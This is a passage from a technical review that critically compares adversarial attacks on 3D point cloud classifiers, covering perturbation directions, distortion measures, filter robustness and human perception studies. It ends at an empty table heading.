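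The attacks by Xiang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues had regularity values of 0.1772 and 0.1658, respectively. GeoA³ was also much harder to filter than an attack by Tsai and colleagues that penalises the Chamfer distance and loose neighbourhoods. After 1% of the points were deleted, 23.84% of the adversarial examples from Tsai and colleagues' attack survived. Using 2,048 or 4,096 points per object hardly changed the results for GeoA³.

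In a further experiment, smoother adversarial clouds were easier to defend against with a filter. GeoA³ normally keeps raising the target class's probability after the attack has succeeded. When Wen and colleagues replaced this loss with one that stops once the target class leads, regularity improved from 0.0968 to 0.0819, but the share of attacks that survived deletion of 20% of the points fell from 11.71% to 4.44%.

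### What people notice

In Wen and colleagues' human study, viewers judged GeoA³'s attacked clouds closer to the original than those from Xiang and colleagues' attack in 82.06% of trials. The study ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It used still pictures of attacked clouds that had fooled PointNet and showed the two versions in random order. Each participant could do at most 30 trials, and at most 50 people saw any one attacked cloud.

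The preference is clear, since chance would give 50%, but the older attack had no protection against outliers, so it is a weak baseline. To test whether people notice the changes at all, a study would have to mix clean and attacked clouds and ask participants which were which. If they did no better than chance, this would support the claim of imperceptibility, at least for still pictures.

Such studies are rare. The papers that compare Eidos, the curvature-invariant attack and the sparse attack of Tang and colleagues with other methods rely on computed measures and pictures. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) also uses pictures to conclude that its own perturbations are very imperceptible and that those of GeoA³ are easy to notice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues likewise call GeoA³'s changes perceivable because the points are unevenly distributed.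 Both papers propose rival methods, while the paper that introduced GeoA³ describes its perturbations as imperceptible. None of the studies described here asked viewers to settle this disagreement.

Two human studies come from research on backdoors, where the attacker alters training data so that a chosen trigger later causes misclassification. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), 20 participants saw a random mix of clean and altered objects and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to have been modified. The ratings of clean objects provide a baseline, which the GeoA³ study lacks. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) also had 20 participants, all of whom had studied computer science and knew some machine learning. They saw ten clean objects, each beside five altered versions, and gave the paper's own method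 the lowest average score for visibility. With only 20 people and ten objects, small differences between methods mean little.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) instead tested whether people found an adversarial object suspicious. Its 105 participants looked at rendered images of an intact traffic cone, an adversarial one and two ordinary broken ones, and said whether each was a valid traffic cone. They generally found the adversarial cone no more suspicious than the intact one. Its changes could be plainly visible without raising suspicion, because people expect traffic cones to be battered.

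*How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a more careful online study design for images. Participants must first pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the study includes six images to check that they are still paying attention. The paper also recommends determining the number of participants by experiment. A study of uncoloured point clouds would not need the colour vision test, but the other checks would apply.

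Research on compression provides indirect evidence about how well these distances match what people see. In these studies, people rate the quality of a cloud that has been compressed and restored, and researchers compare the ratings with computed measures. Javaheri, Brites and colleagues (2020), in *A generalized Hausdorff distance based quality metric for point cloud geometry*, found that a measure based on the ordinary HD correlated poorly with the ratings. A generalised version, which uses a chosen rank among the nearest-point distances instead of always the largest, did better than the standard geometry measures. *Inferring Point Cloud Quality via Graph Similarity* (2020) reviews earlier experiments and reaches a similar conclusion about measures based on distances between points. In *Which One is Better* (2021), participants easily recognised distorted geometry. These results do not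 give a threshold for attacks, because compression errors differ from adversarial ones and rating quality is a different task from noticing a change. They are still evidence against treating a low HD as proof that people see no change.

Newer attacks make more specific assumptions about perception. *EIA* (Wang, Peng and colleagues) assumes that people tolerate changes at edges better than changes on flat regions. *Topo-ADV* (2026) assumes that people are sensitive to irregular density, and so infers that a point cloud looks plausible if its points are evenly spaced. Both assumptions are reasonable, and a well-controlled study could test them.

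### Meeting several measures at once

Eidos minimises distortion without having to balance it against the attack loss through a weight. While the network still classifies the object correctly, the attack follows the gradient of the attack loss. Once the network is wrong, it moves in a direction that reduces distortion. Let $d$ be the unit vector along the gradient of the distortion and $g$ the unit vector along that of the attack loss. Eidos steps against

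$$v = d - (d \cdot g)\,g,$$

which is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $g$. To a first approximation, such a step leaves the attack loss unchanged. If a step does restore the correct class, the attack goes back to following the loss. With several distortion measures, Eidos makes their directions perpendicular to one another as well, takes a step for each in turn, and keeps the misclassified cloud with the lowest sum of measures.

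Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 objects. Every version of the attack in the following table fooled PointNet every time. "Curvature" here means the curvature term from GeoA³.

| Measures minimised | $l_2$ (10⁻¹) | CD (10⁻⁴) | HD (10⁻²) | Curvature (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| HD | 5.76 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Curvature | 7.26 | 3.47 | 5.07 | 0.20 |
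| $l_2$ and HD | 2.23 | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| $l_2$ and curvature | 2.40 | 1.31 | 2.11 | 0.09 |
| HD and curvature | 5.83 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| All four | 3.37 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

No version is best on every measure. Minimising the HD alone gives the worst curvature, and minimising curvature alone gives the worst HD. The geometry would suggest this, since small independent movements of many points keep the HD low but roughen the surface, while a smooth bulge preserves curvature but moves some points far.

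Surprisingly, the $l_2$ penalty alone produces lower curvature than minimising curvature alone, and combining the two produces the lowest. A perturbation that is small everywhere cannot bend the surface much, whereas the curvature term does not penalise large displacements.

Eidos removes the weight between misclassification and distortion, but the unweighted sum it uses to select the final cloud also implicitly favours some distortion measures over others. When all four measures are used, the average $l_2$ norm is 0.337 and the average HD is 0.0071, so the choice of cloud depends largely on the $l_2$ norm.

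### Comparing attacks at their highest success rate

An attack that fails half the time can easily have low distortion. Tang and colleagues therefore tune every attack to its highest success rate before comparing distortions, a practice for which they cite *Manifold Constraints for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2024). In their comparison with attacks that move nearly all points, every method reaches 100% success, so the average distortions cover the same objects.

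Comparing attacks at their highest success rates is fairer than comparing them at arbitrary settings, but the result depends heavily on the hardest objects. Suppose an attack with one movement limit for all objects fools the network on 95 of 100 at a limit of 0.05 and needs 0.20 for the other five. At its highest success rate, it may use 0.20 on all 100. An attack that searches for the smallest change to each object uses 0.20 only on those five, so its average distortion is much lower even if both attacks need the same movement for every object.

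When attacks differ in their highest success rates, the bias can go in the opposite direction. Suppose one attack succeeds only on 60 easy objects, with an average distortion of 0.02. A second attack has the same average on those objects but also succeeds on 40 hard ones, with an average of 0.06. If only successful attacks are counted, the second attack's overall average is 0.036, so it looks more perceptible even though it is the better attack. In the experiments of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, GeoA³ succeeded on 61.4% of objects against Point Transformer and Eidos succeeded on all of them, so comparing their average distortions could mislead in this way.

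A plot of success against distortion avoids both problems. For each distortion level, it shows the share of all objects on which the attack succeeds with less distortion. In the curves Zhang, Cheng and colleagues plot for PointNet with DUP-Net, SI-Adv reaches a higher final success rate than Eidos, but Eidos succeeds more often when only a small distortion is allowed.

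## Choosing the direction in which each point moves

GeoA³ and Eidos let each point move in any direction and use distortion measures to keep the change to the shape small. Other attacks restrict the direction. According to *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable* (2025), the main strategies for making attacks hard to notice include moving points along the normal, moving them in the tangent plane and adaptively combining the two. Supporters of normal moves and supporters of tangent moves each claim that theirs are less visible, and both have a sound geometrical argument.

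### Splitting the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the attack loss at a point and $n$ the unit normal estimated from the point's neighbours. Then

$$g = (g\cdot n)\,n \;+\; \big(g-(g\cdot n)\,n\big),$$

where the first term is the normal part and the second the tangent part.

Suppose a point lies at the bottom of a sphere of radius 0.5 centred on the origin, at (0, 0, −0.5). Its gradient is $g$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and its estimated normal is $n$ = (0, 0, 1), which here happens to point into the sphere. The normal part is then (0, 0, 0.8) and the tangent part (0.6, 0, 0). A step of 0.05 against the gradient, or against one of its parts, gives these results:

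| Direction of the step | New position | First-order fall in the loss | Distance from the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the whole gradient | (−0.03, 0, −0.54) | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Normal part only | (0, 0, −0.55) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Tangent part only | (−0.05, 0, −0.5) | 0.03 | 0.0025 |

The tangent step lowers the loss by 40% less than the full gradient step, but it leaves the point about sixteen times closer to the surface. To lower the loss by the full 0.05, a tangent step would have to be 0.083 long and would end 0.007 off the sphere, while a normal step would have to be 0.0625 long and would end 0.0625 off it. For the same fall in the loss, the unrestricted step therefore has the smallest $l_2$ norm, but the tangent step keeps the point closest to the surface.

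For a single point, a step along the normal is worse than an unrestricted step on both counts, so the argument for normal steps has to be based on how a point's position changes relative to its neighbours.

### Moving along the normal

*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, by Liu and Hu, confines each point to the line through its normal. The attack, ITA, searches for one signed length $\Delta_i$ per point instead of three coordinates:

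$$p_i' = p_i + \Delta_i\, n_i, \qquad |\Delta_i| < B.$$

It minimises a targeted attack loss plus Hausdorff and Chamfer penalties, and a separate component helps the attack transfer to other networks.

Liu and Hu justify the design by arguing that moving points along their normals resembles zooming slightly in or out, which preserves most of the shape. They add that the strict bound $B$ keeps the offsets between neighbouring points from changing much.

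The comparison with zooming holds only if neighbouring points move by similar amounts to the same side, which the constraint doesn't require. The constraint prevents tall spikes but still allows a rough surface. If two points on a flat panel are 0.04 apart and the bound is 0.02, one can rise by nearly 0.02 while the other sinks by nearly 0.02, leaving a slope of almost 45 degrees between them.

They tested several bounds on PointNet. For the attacks that move points in any direction, $B$ is the radius of a ball around each point.

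| Attack | $B$ = 0.01 | $B$ = 0.02 | $B$ = 0.03 | $B$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 13% | 24% | 45% | 73% |
| GeoA³ | 79% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| ITA | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ball contains every position that ITA can reach, so the best possible unrestricted attack must do at least as well as the best attack that moves points only along the normal. The older attacks had lower success rates because they searched the ball less effectively. Liu and Hu similarly conclude that the other attacks have trouble finding the direction they need. The table is good evidence that the restriction makes the search easier, but it can't show that moves along the normal are inherently stronger.

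Liu and Hu chose a bound of 0.02. When they removed it, the Hausdorff distance (HD) rose from 0.0052 to 0.0087 and the geometric regularity from 0.0671 to 0.0784. Both remained well below GeoA³'s values of 0.0175 and 0.0968, so the bound accounts for less than half of ITA's advantage. Their formula squares the HD, but the published values are evidently unsquared, because a squared HD could not exceed 0.0004 within a bound of 0.02.

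The comparison also included a point-to-plane distance, which counts only the part of the offset between each new point and its nearest original point that lies along the normal. This is a demanding test for ITA because it counts movement along the normal in full and ignores movement along the surface. ITA still had the lowest value on PointNet, 0.0927 compared with 0.1243 for GeoA³, although the scale is unclear because both the formula and the bound imply much smaller numbers. However, none of the other attacks was restricted to tangent moves, and an attack with that restriction would score zero on a flat surface.

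*NormalAttack* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also concentrates the perturbation along normals, but for almost the opposite reason: to deform the underlying surface, since a tiny deformation can then be enough to fool the network. It directs more of the deformation to regions of larger curvature, where it is harder to notice. The attack was tested on PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv, a network that adapts image-style convolution to points.

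The two arguments for moving points along their normals conflict with each other. If these moves work because they change the surface efficiently, they cannot also leave it unharmed, so the attack has to rely on small displacements or on moving points where viewers are less likely to notice.

### Moving along the surface

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, remove the normal part instead. Their attack is SI-Adv. It gives each point its own set of axes, two in the tangent plane and the third along the normal, using a shift $T_i$ and a rotation $R_i$:

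$$p_i' = R_i(p_i + T_i), \qquad p_i = R_i^\top p_i' - T_i.$$

Here $p_i'$ is the same point in the new coordinates. The attack computes the gradient in these coordinates, sets its third component to zero, takes a step and converts the result back. A rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, so this is equivalent to subtracting $(g\cdot n)\,n$ from the gradient $g$.

The length of what remains is the point's sensitivity:

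$$s_i = \|g_i - (g_i\cdot n_i)\,n_i\|.$$

A point's sensitivity is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the point moves within its tangent plane. In the sphere example, it is 0.6. A point with a large gradient can still have low sensitivity if the gradient is mostly along the normal.

With full access to the network, SI-Adv takes 50 steps of size 0.007 and recomputes the axes after each one, which helps keep points close to curved surfaces. On the sphere, one tangent step of 0.05 leaves a point 0.0025 off the surface, while ten steps of 0.005 leave it only about 0.00025 off if the normals are accurate.

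Huang and colleagues compared SI-Adv with other untargeted attacks, allowing each coordinate to change by at most 0.16. Every attack in the comparison succeeded on at least 99.4% of objects.

| Attack | PointNet, CD (10⁻⁴) | PointNet, HD (10⁻²) | DGCNN, CD (10⁻⁴) | DGCNN, HD (10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.00 | 3.05 | 16.77 | 2.40 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.25 | 2.11 | 10.12 | 2.46 |
| SI-Adv | 2.15 | 2.04 | 6.33 | 1.27 |

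On DGCNN, SI-Adv roughly halved the HD, but on PointNet it hardly improved on the attack of Xiang and colleagues. The attacks differed much more clearly with an outlier filter in front of PointNet. SI-Adv still succeeded on 97.4% of objects, compared with 69.6% for GeoA³ and 12.0% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. This fits the claim that SI-Adv leaves few points off the surface.

The sensitivity scores were also similar across networks. Huang and colleagues selected the 30% most sensitive points of each object using scores computed for PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet, which groups points along curves. The selections for two networks had 75.8% of their points in common on average, compared with 30% for random selections.

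They used this similarity to build a black-box attack that needs only the attacked network's class scores. A substitute network, DGCNN in the main experiments, ranks the points by sensitivity and provides a tangent direction for each. Starting with the most sensitive point, the attack tries a fixed step along that direction and one in the opposite direction, because the slope in the attacked network may have the opposite sign. It keeps a step that lowers the score of the true class.

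The closest earlier method is SimBA, an image attack that tries changes along random perpendicular directions and keeps the useful ones.

| Attacked network | SimBA, average queries | SI-Adv, average queries | SimBA, success | SI-Adv, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 683.8 | 417.0 | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| PAConv | 73.2 | 53.9 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CurveNet | 114.5 | 81.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

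The choice of ranking matters a lot. When the points were ranked by the effect of deleting them, the attack on PointNet++ needed 987.9 queries on average and succeeded on 92.6% of objects. Deleting a point is a very large change, so its effect is a poor guide to the effect of moving the point slightly.

The query-based attack distorts the shape considerably, though, because its reported results use a step of 0.32 on objects scaled to a unit cube. On a sphere of radius 0.5, one tangent step of that length ends 0.094 off the surface. Smaller steps keep the points closer to the surface but need more queries. The name "shape-invariant" therefore suits the white-box attack, which takes many short steps, much better than the query-based one.

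### A flat panel, an edge and a thin rod

Liu and Hu object to uneven spacing between points, while Huang and colleagues object to points that leave the surface. On a flat panel, the first objection favors moving points perpendicular to the panel, and the second favors moving them within its plane.

Suppose the points on the panel form a square grid with a spacing of 0.04. Moving neighbours by the same amount along the normal shifts the surface but keeps their spacing, while sliding them in the tangent plane changes their spacing but keeps the surface in place. Two neighbours that each slide 0.02 towards one another end up at the same point, and sliding the same distance apart doubles the gap between them to 0.08.

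The viewpoint can affect which change looks worse, so a still picture can favour either method. When a flat panel is seen from the front, tangent moves create visible clumps and gaps, while normal moves barely show because they run along the line of sight. From the side, the panel is a thin line. Normal moves make it ragged, but tangent moves leave it straight.

On the panel, the HD tends to be lower for tangent moves than for moves off the surface. Every place inside the grid is within 0.028 of an old point, so points can slide any distance within the grid and the one-way HD from the new cloud to the old will not exceed 0.028. But raising a point by 0.05 gives a one-way HD of 0.05.

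Tangent moves lose much of their advantage at an edge or on a thin rod. The following distances from the surface are for points moved by 0.05, and outward moves follow the normal. The edge point lies where two faces meet at a right angle, and its normal points midway between them. The rod has a radius of 0.02.

| Shape | Along the normal | Along the tangent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 0.05 | 0 |
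| Right-angled edge | 0.05 | 0 along the edge, 0.035 across it |
| Thin rod | 0.05 | 0 along the rod, 0.034 round it |

Moving points along the surface normal also loses its advantage on a thin rod. If every point on a rod of radius 0.02 moves outwards by 0.02, the radius doubles, and so does the spacing between points around the rod. A limit that looks strict on a large panel can therefore allow changes that make a thin chair leg unrecognizable.

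The estimated normals are least reliable in these places. ITA, SI-Adv and CIM (another attack that uses normals) measure the neighbours' offsets from the point itself, not from the neighbours' mean. For a point exactly on a right-angled edge with evenly spread neighbours, these offsets vary equally in every direction perpendicular to the edge, so small irregularities in the sampling determine which of these directions becomes the normal.

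On a rod of radius $r$, a point's neighbours may surround the whole rod. If they are evenly spread, the mean square of their offsets is $1.5r^2$ along the true normal but only $0.5r^2$ along the tangent around the rod. The estimated normal therefore points along that tangent. An attack meant to move points along the normal then slides them sideways, and one meant to move them along the surface can push them straight off it.

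Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SI-Adv has trouble at edges, corners and other areas of high curvature, where the normals may be inaccurate and even a correct tangent step can leave the surface. They recommend smaller steps and more iterations, which help keep points near the surface but don't correct a wrong normal. Another option is to adjust the directions with a learned model of the surface, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) does.

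### Letting curvature decide

An attack can choose the direction separately for each point, based on the local shape. In *Rethinking Perturbation Directions for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared normal and tangent attacks with one that follows the unrestricted gradient. They found that curvature affects normal and tangent attacks differently. Their attack, NTA, therefore chooses between the two directions based on the curvature around each point. They tested it on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, with the same three types of network as NormalAttack.

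The geometry of a sphere explains part of this difference. A tangent step of length $d$ ends

$$\sqrt{R^2+d^2}-R \;\approx\; \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

from a sphere of radius $R$, where the approximation holds for short steps. With $d$ = 0.05, the distance is 0.0025 for a radius of 0.5, 0.012 for 0.1 and 0.034 for 0.02. An outward normal step always ends 0.05 away. The tangent step thus has a twentyfold advantage on the largest sphere and less than a twofold one on the smallest.

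In *Hiding Imperceptible Noise in Curvature-Aware Patches for 3D Point Cloud Attack*, Yang, Liu and colleagues move points along the tangent plane in smooth patches and along the normal in sharp ones. But on a sphere of any radius, a tangent step ends closer to the surface than a normal step of the same length, so distance from the surface alone cannot justify switching to the normal.

Normal moves in sharp regions have to be justified by perception or by the strength of the attack. HiT-ADV, the attack from *Hide in Thicket* (2024), and EIA, from Wang and colleagues, both assume that people tolerate changes better in these regions. If that is true, a normal move at an edge could be less noticeable than a shorter one on a flat panel. A study could test this by comparing normal and tangent moves of equal length, on flat and sharp regions and from several viewpoints.

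CIM, the curvature-invariant method of Zhang, Gu and colleagues, also uses both the tangent and normal directions but restricts each. They assume that moving a point along the surface does less damage in the tangent direction where the surface bends less. On a cylinder, for example, points can slide along the axis without changing the shape. They also assume that moving a point in the negative normal direction does less damage than moving it in the positive one.

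To apply the first assumption, CIM reuses the eigenvalues from the estimation of the normal, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \lambda_3$, with directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and the normal $e_3$. It treats $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the largest and smallest curvature in the tangent plane, and keeps only the part of the tangent gradient along

$$x' = \begin{cases} e_2 & \text{if } c < 0.3,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\lambda_2 e_1 + \lambda_1 e_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad c = \frac{\lambda_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}}.$$

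If the two values differ greatly, the point can move only along $e_2$. If they are similar, the permitted direction lies between the two directions, usually closer to $e_2$.

These eigenvalues measure how widely the neighbours spread, not how sharply the surface bends. On a rod thick enough for the normal to be correct, the neighbours spread farthest along the axis, where the rod does not bend. So $e_1$ runs along the axis and $e_2$ round the rod, and the rule as printed favours the direction it was meant to suppress. On a flat panel, the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, and CIM keeps one diagonal of the tangent plane and discards the other, although both are equally safe.

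The rule for normals has a similar problem. CIM sets the normal component of the gradient to zero if it is positive and keeps it if it is negative. The update then subtracts the gradient, so the point moves in the positive normal direction, contrary to the second assumption. Also, the eigenvectors do not determine which side is positive. In the sphere example, CIM would remove the normal component if $n$ is (0, 0, 1) but keep it if the software returns (0, 0, −1), although the surface and the gradient are the same.

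The experiments are easier to interpret with this in mind. Zhang, Gu and colleagues applied the two rules separately in attacks on PointNet:

| Rules applied | HD (10⁻²) | Change in Gaussian curvature (10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Normal rule only | 3.63 | 5.33 |
| Tangent rule only | 3.36 | 4.24 |
| Both | 3.29 | 4.18 |

The normal rule alone had almost no effect, as expected if the positive side is arbitrary. The tangent rule produced nearly all of the improvement. This may be because limiting each point to one tangent direction reduces distortion whichever direction is chosen, or because the code orders the directions differently from the printed formulas. Swapping $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the code and repeating the attack would help distinguish these explanations.

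Zhang, Gu and colleagues report that CIM changes Gaussian curvature 14.5% less than SI-Adv, on average across four networks. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, later compared the two attacks but did not measure the change in curvature. On ModelNet40, the attacks were almost equal in Chamfer distance and $l_2$ norm. Against DGCNN, CIM had a higher Hausdorff distance than SI-Adv, at 0.0221 compared with 0.0196. On the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, CIM's $l_2$ norm was 7% to 10% lower. Any advantage of CIM over SI-Adv in these measures is therefore small and depends on the data.

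### How far each point moves

Chen, Li and colleagues address the length of the step instead of its direction. They argue that points differ in their influence on the network and objects differ in how much change they need, so a uniform step wastes movement. Their first attack, WAAttack, gives each point a weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|G\|_\infty},$$

where $\|G\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any gradient coordinate in the cloud. It multiplies the step size $\eta$ by this weight and by a unit vector in the direction of the update. If that vector is the direction of the point's own gradient, the displacement becomes

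$$\delta_i = -\eta\,\omega_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|} = -\frac{\eta}{\|G\|_\infty}\,g_i.$$

This is the whole-cloud step of the 2019 attacks with a different scale. Suppose the largest coordinate is 0.8 and the step size is 0.007. A point with a gradient of length 1 moves 0.00875, and one with a gradient of length 0.1 moves a tenth as far. In their test on DGCNN, the weights greatly reduced the CD and $l_2$ norm but slightly increased the HD, as expected when an attack concentrates movement on a few influential points.

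The adaptive step size is the newer part of the method. After each trial step, WAAttack divides the fall in the loss by the loss at the start of the attack. If the result is above 0.04, the step size stays the same. If the result is positive but no higher than 0.04, the attack multiplies the step size by 1.6. If the loss has not fallen, the attack multiplies the step size by 0.8. Chen, Li and colleagues found that adapting the step size raised the success rate and shortened the attack on all four networks in their test.

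Their second attack, SubAttack, randomly divides the points into four subsets of 256. At each iteration, it tries one step on each of the 15 possible combinations of subsets and scores the result as

$$S = (\text{fall in the loss}) - 0.1\,\big(1000\,\mathrm{CD} + 100\,\mathrm{HD} + 0.1\,\|\Delta\|_2\big).$$

The attack then moves only the points in the best combination. The subsets are random samples of the whole object, not connected regions such as a leg or a wing. The chosen combination can change between iterations, so the attack may eventually move most of the points even if it moves few at a time.

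On PointNet and ModelNet40, all the attacks below succeeded on at least 99.9% of objects:

| Attack | CD (10⁻⁴) | HD (10⁻²) | $l_2$ norm | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 6.55 | 0.56 | 1.359 | 97.24 |
| SI-Adv | 3.72 | 2.57 | 0.561 | 0.99 |
| CIM | 3.81 | 2.51 | 0.560 | 1.36 |
| WAAttack | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.181 | 0.26 |
| SubAttack | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.163 | 0.98 |

Neither of the new attacks needs normals, yet both have far lower distortion than SI-Adv and CIM on all three measures. Judging by these distances, controlling the step length therefore seems to matter at least as much as choosing between normal and tangent moves. Direction may still matter, because SI-Adv and CIM might also improve with adaptive steps. A fairer comparison would apply the same step-length rule to unrestricted, normal and tangent moves, and would also measure curvature and spacing.

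Most of the reduction in distortion comes from WAAttack, and a smaller part comes from the subsets. Using more subsets reduces distortion further but takes longer, because the number of combinations to compare grows quickly. In an experiment on DGCNN, going from four subsets to eight lowered the CD from 0.000210 to 0.000169, but it raised the number of combinations from 15 to 255 and the time per object from 2.01 to 13.79 seconds. The exact gain from four subsets is uncertain. The main results for the same network and number of subsets give a CD of 0.000289 and a time of 0.98 seconds, and Chen, Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

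## Preserving the surface and choosing where to disturb it

Rules about normal and tangent directions apply to each point separately, so neighbouring points can still bunch together or spread apart. Some attacks therefore constrain whole patches of the surface. Others allow the shape to change but target places where the change might be hard to see.

### Even spacing and flux

Tang, Huang and colleagues, in *FLAT* (2024), blame visible traces of an attack mainly on changes in uniformity, meaning how evenly the points are spaced. Their attack tries to keep the original spacing, whether or not that spacing was even. It treats the displacements as a vector field, like the flow of a fluid. The flux of a field $f$ through a closed surface $\Omega$ with outward normal $n$ is the net amount that flows out:

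$$\Phi = \iint_{\Omega} f\cdot n\; dS.$$

Flux is positive when the points inside are spreading apart and negative when they are bunching together. If all the points move in parallel, the flux is zero because as much flows in on one side as out on the other.

Computing this integral requires a continuous field, which software would have to interpolate from scattered displacements. FLAT uses a shortcut. It draws a ball of radius $r$ around a chosen point, extends every displacement inside the ball in a straight line to the boundary, and adds up the outward components there. If $\rho_j$ is a point's distance from the centre and $\theta_j$ the angle between its displacement and the line from the centre to the point, the published formula simplifies to

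$$\tilde\Phi = \sum_j \|\delta_j\|\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\rho_j^2}{r^2}\sin^2\theta_j}.$$

Suppose four points lie on a flat panel in a ball of radius 0.1. They are to the left, to the right, above and below the centre, each 0.06 from it. Adjacent points are 0.085 apart, and each point moves by 0.01.

| Movement | New gap between adjacent points | True flux | Simplified flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outwards from the centre | 0.099 | positive | 0.040 |
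| Inwards to the centre | 0.071 | negative | 0.040 |
| All to the right | 0.085 | zero | 0.036 |
| Round the centre | 0.086 | zero | 0.032 |
| All straight off the panel | 0.085 | zero | 0.032 |

A straight line that starts inside a ball always leaves it outwards, so the simplified flux is never negative and gives spreading and bunching the same value. The parallel slide, which preserves the spacing exactly, scores only 10% lower. Any movement at right angles to the line from the centre gets the lowest value. On the panel, that includes movement off the surface, even if some points rise while others sink.

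FLAT starts from the directions of IFGM, an attack that repeats a simple gradient step. It then places 20 balls of radius 0.1 far apart on the object and selects those whose simplified flux exceeds the median. It reduces the flux in these balls by turning the displacements, using gradient descent on the angles $\theta_j$. Finally, it sets the length of each displacement with a procedure from ITA, the attack that moves points along their normals. Tang and colleagues first tried to adjust directions and lengths together, but the optimiser tended to reduce the flux just by shortening the displacements.

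The published settings allow little turning. With a step size of 0.02, each adjustment can turn a vector of length 1 by at most 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees, and a displacement of length 0.01 by a hundredth of that. The attack uses eight cycles. On a cube with sides of length 1, ten balls of radius 0.1 would cover only about 5% of the surface. The code may scale the vectors differently from the printed formulas, but with these settings it is hard to see how turning alone could produce large improvements.

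Tang and colleagues measured spacing by comparing the number and average distance of each point's neighbours before and after the attack. A lower value means a smaller change.

| Attack, on ModelNet40 | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.505 | 0.298 |
| GeoA³ | 0.196 | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.308 |
| SI-Adv | 0.121 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| ITA | 0.121 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.270 |
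| FLAT | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.155 | 0.142 |

In the table, FLAT changes the spacing least on all four networks, though its lead over ITA on DGCNN is small. On PointNet, ITA changes the spacing as much as SI-Adv does, even though SI-Adv slides points along the surface. This qualifies the conclusion in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, drawn from pictures, that ITA leaves no uneven spacing.

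Penalising this density measure directly preserved spacing even better. On PointNet, it lowered the measure from 0.097 to 0.084, but the attack took 15 iterations instead of 8 and the Hausdorff distance (HD) rose from 0.0037 to 0.0171. Using the true flux instead of the shortcut lowered the earth mover's distance (EMD) from 0.0046 to 0.0034, but raised the HD to 0.0103 and the time per object from 2 to 150 seconds. The shortcut is therefore much more practical, but it is a different quantity from flux and leads to different perturbations.

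### Leading points back to the surface

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* takes the opposite view of movement along the surface. It argues that people notice points that leave the surface, so points can move somewhat farther if they stay on it. The paper claims to be the first to attribute the visibility of attacks to points leaving the surface, although attacks in 2019 projected points back onto the triangles of a CAD model for the same reason.

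Instead of the triangles, the new method needs a network trained to remove noise from point clouds. Such a network can learn in which direction the density of points increases most steeply. As the density is highest at the surface, these directions form a field that leads back to it:

$$\mathcal F(q) = \nabla_q \log Q_S(q),$$

where $Q_S$ approximates the density of points around the surface $S$. At each iteration, the attack corrects the unit direction $d_i$ in which it is about to move a point:

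$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + 0.5\,\|p_i'-p_i\|\,\frac{\mathcal F(p_i')}{\|\mathcal F(p_i')\|}.$$

For example, suppose a point is 0.04 above its original place on a tabletop and the next direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The field points straight down, so the correction is (0, 0, −0.02), and the new direction is (0.6, 0, 0.78), a turn of only 0.7 degrees.

The paper describes the correction as stronger for points farther from the surface, but the formula uses the distance from the point's original position. A point that has slid 0.04 along a tabletop therefore gets as strong a correction as one that has risen 0.04 above it, although the first point is still on the surface and doesn't need to be moved back to it. Dividing the field by its length also removes information about the distance to the surface. On the surface, where the ideal field is zero, the direction of the correction would depend on small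 errors in the network's output.

In the paper's test on PointNet, the field still lowered the Chamfer distance (CD) from 0.000227 to 0.000111 and the HD from 0.0052 to 0.0036. Reversing the field, so that it pushed points away from the surface, raised the CD to 0.000257 and the HD to 0.0054. The field's direction therefore matters, but this test does not measure how far the points end up from the surface.

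Both papers also added their corrections to existing attacks on PointNet. They report identical results for the attacks without the corrections, so the corrections can be compared.

| Attack | CD (10⁻⁴), alone | With flux | With field | HD (10⁻²), alone | With flux | With field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
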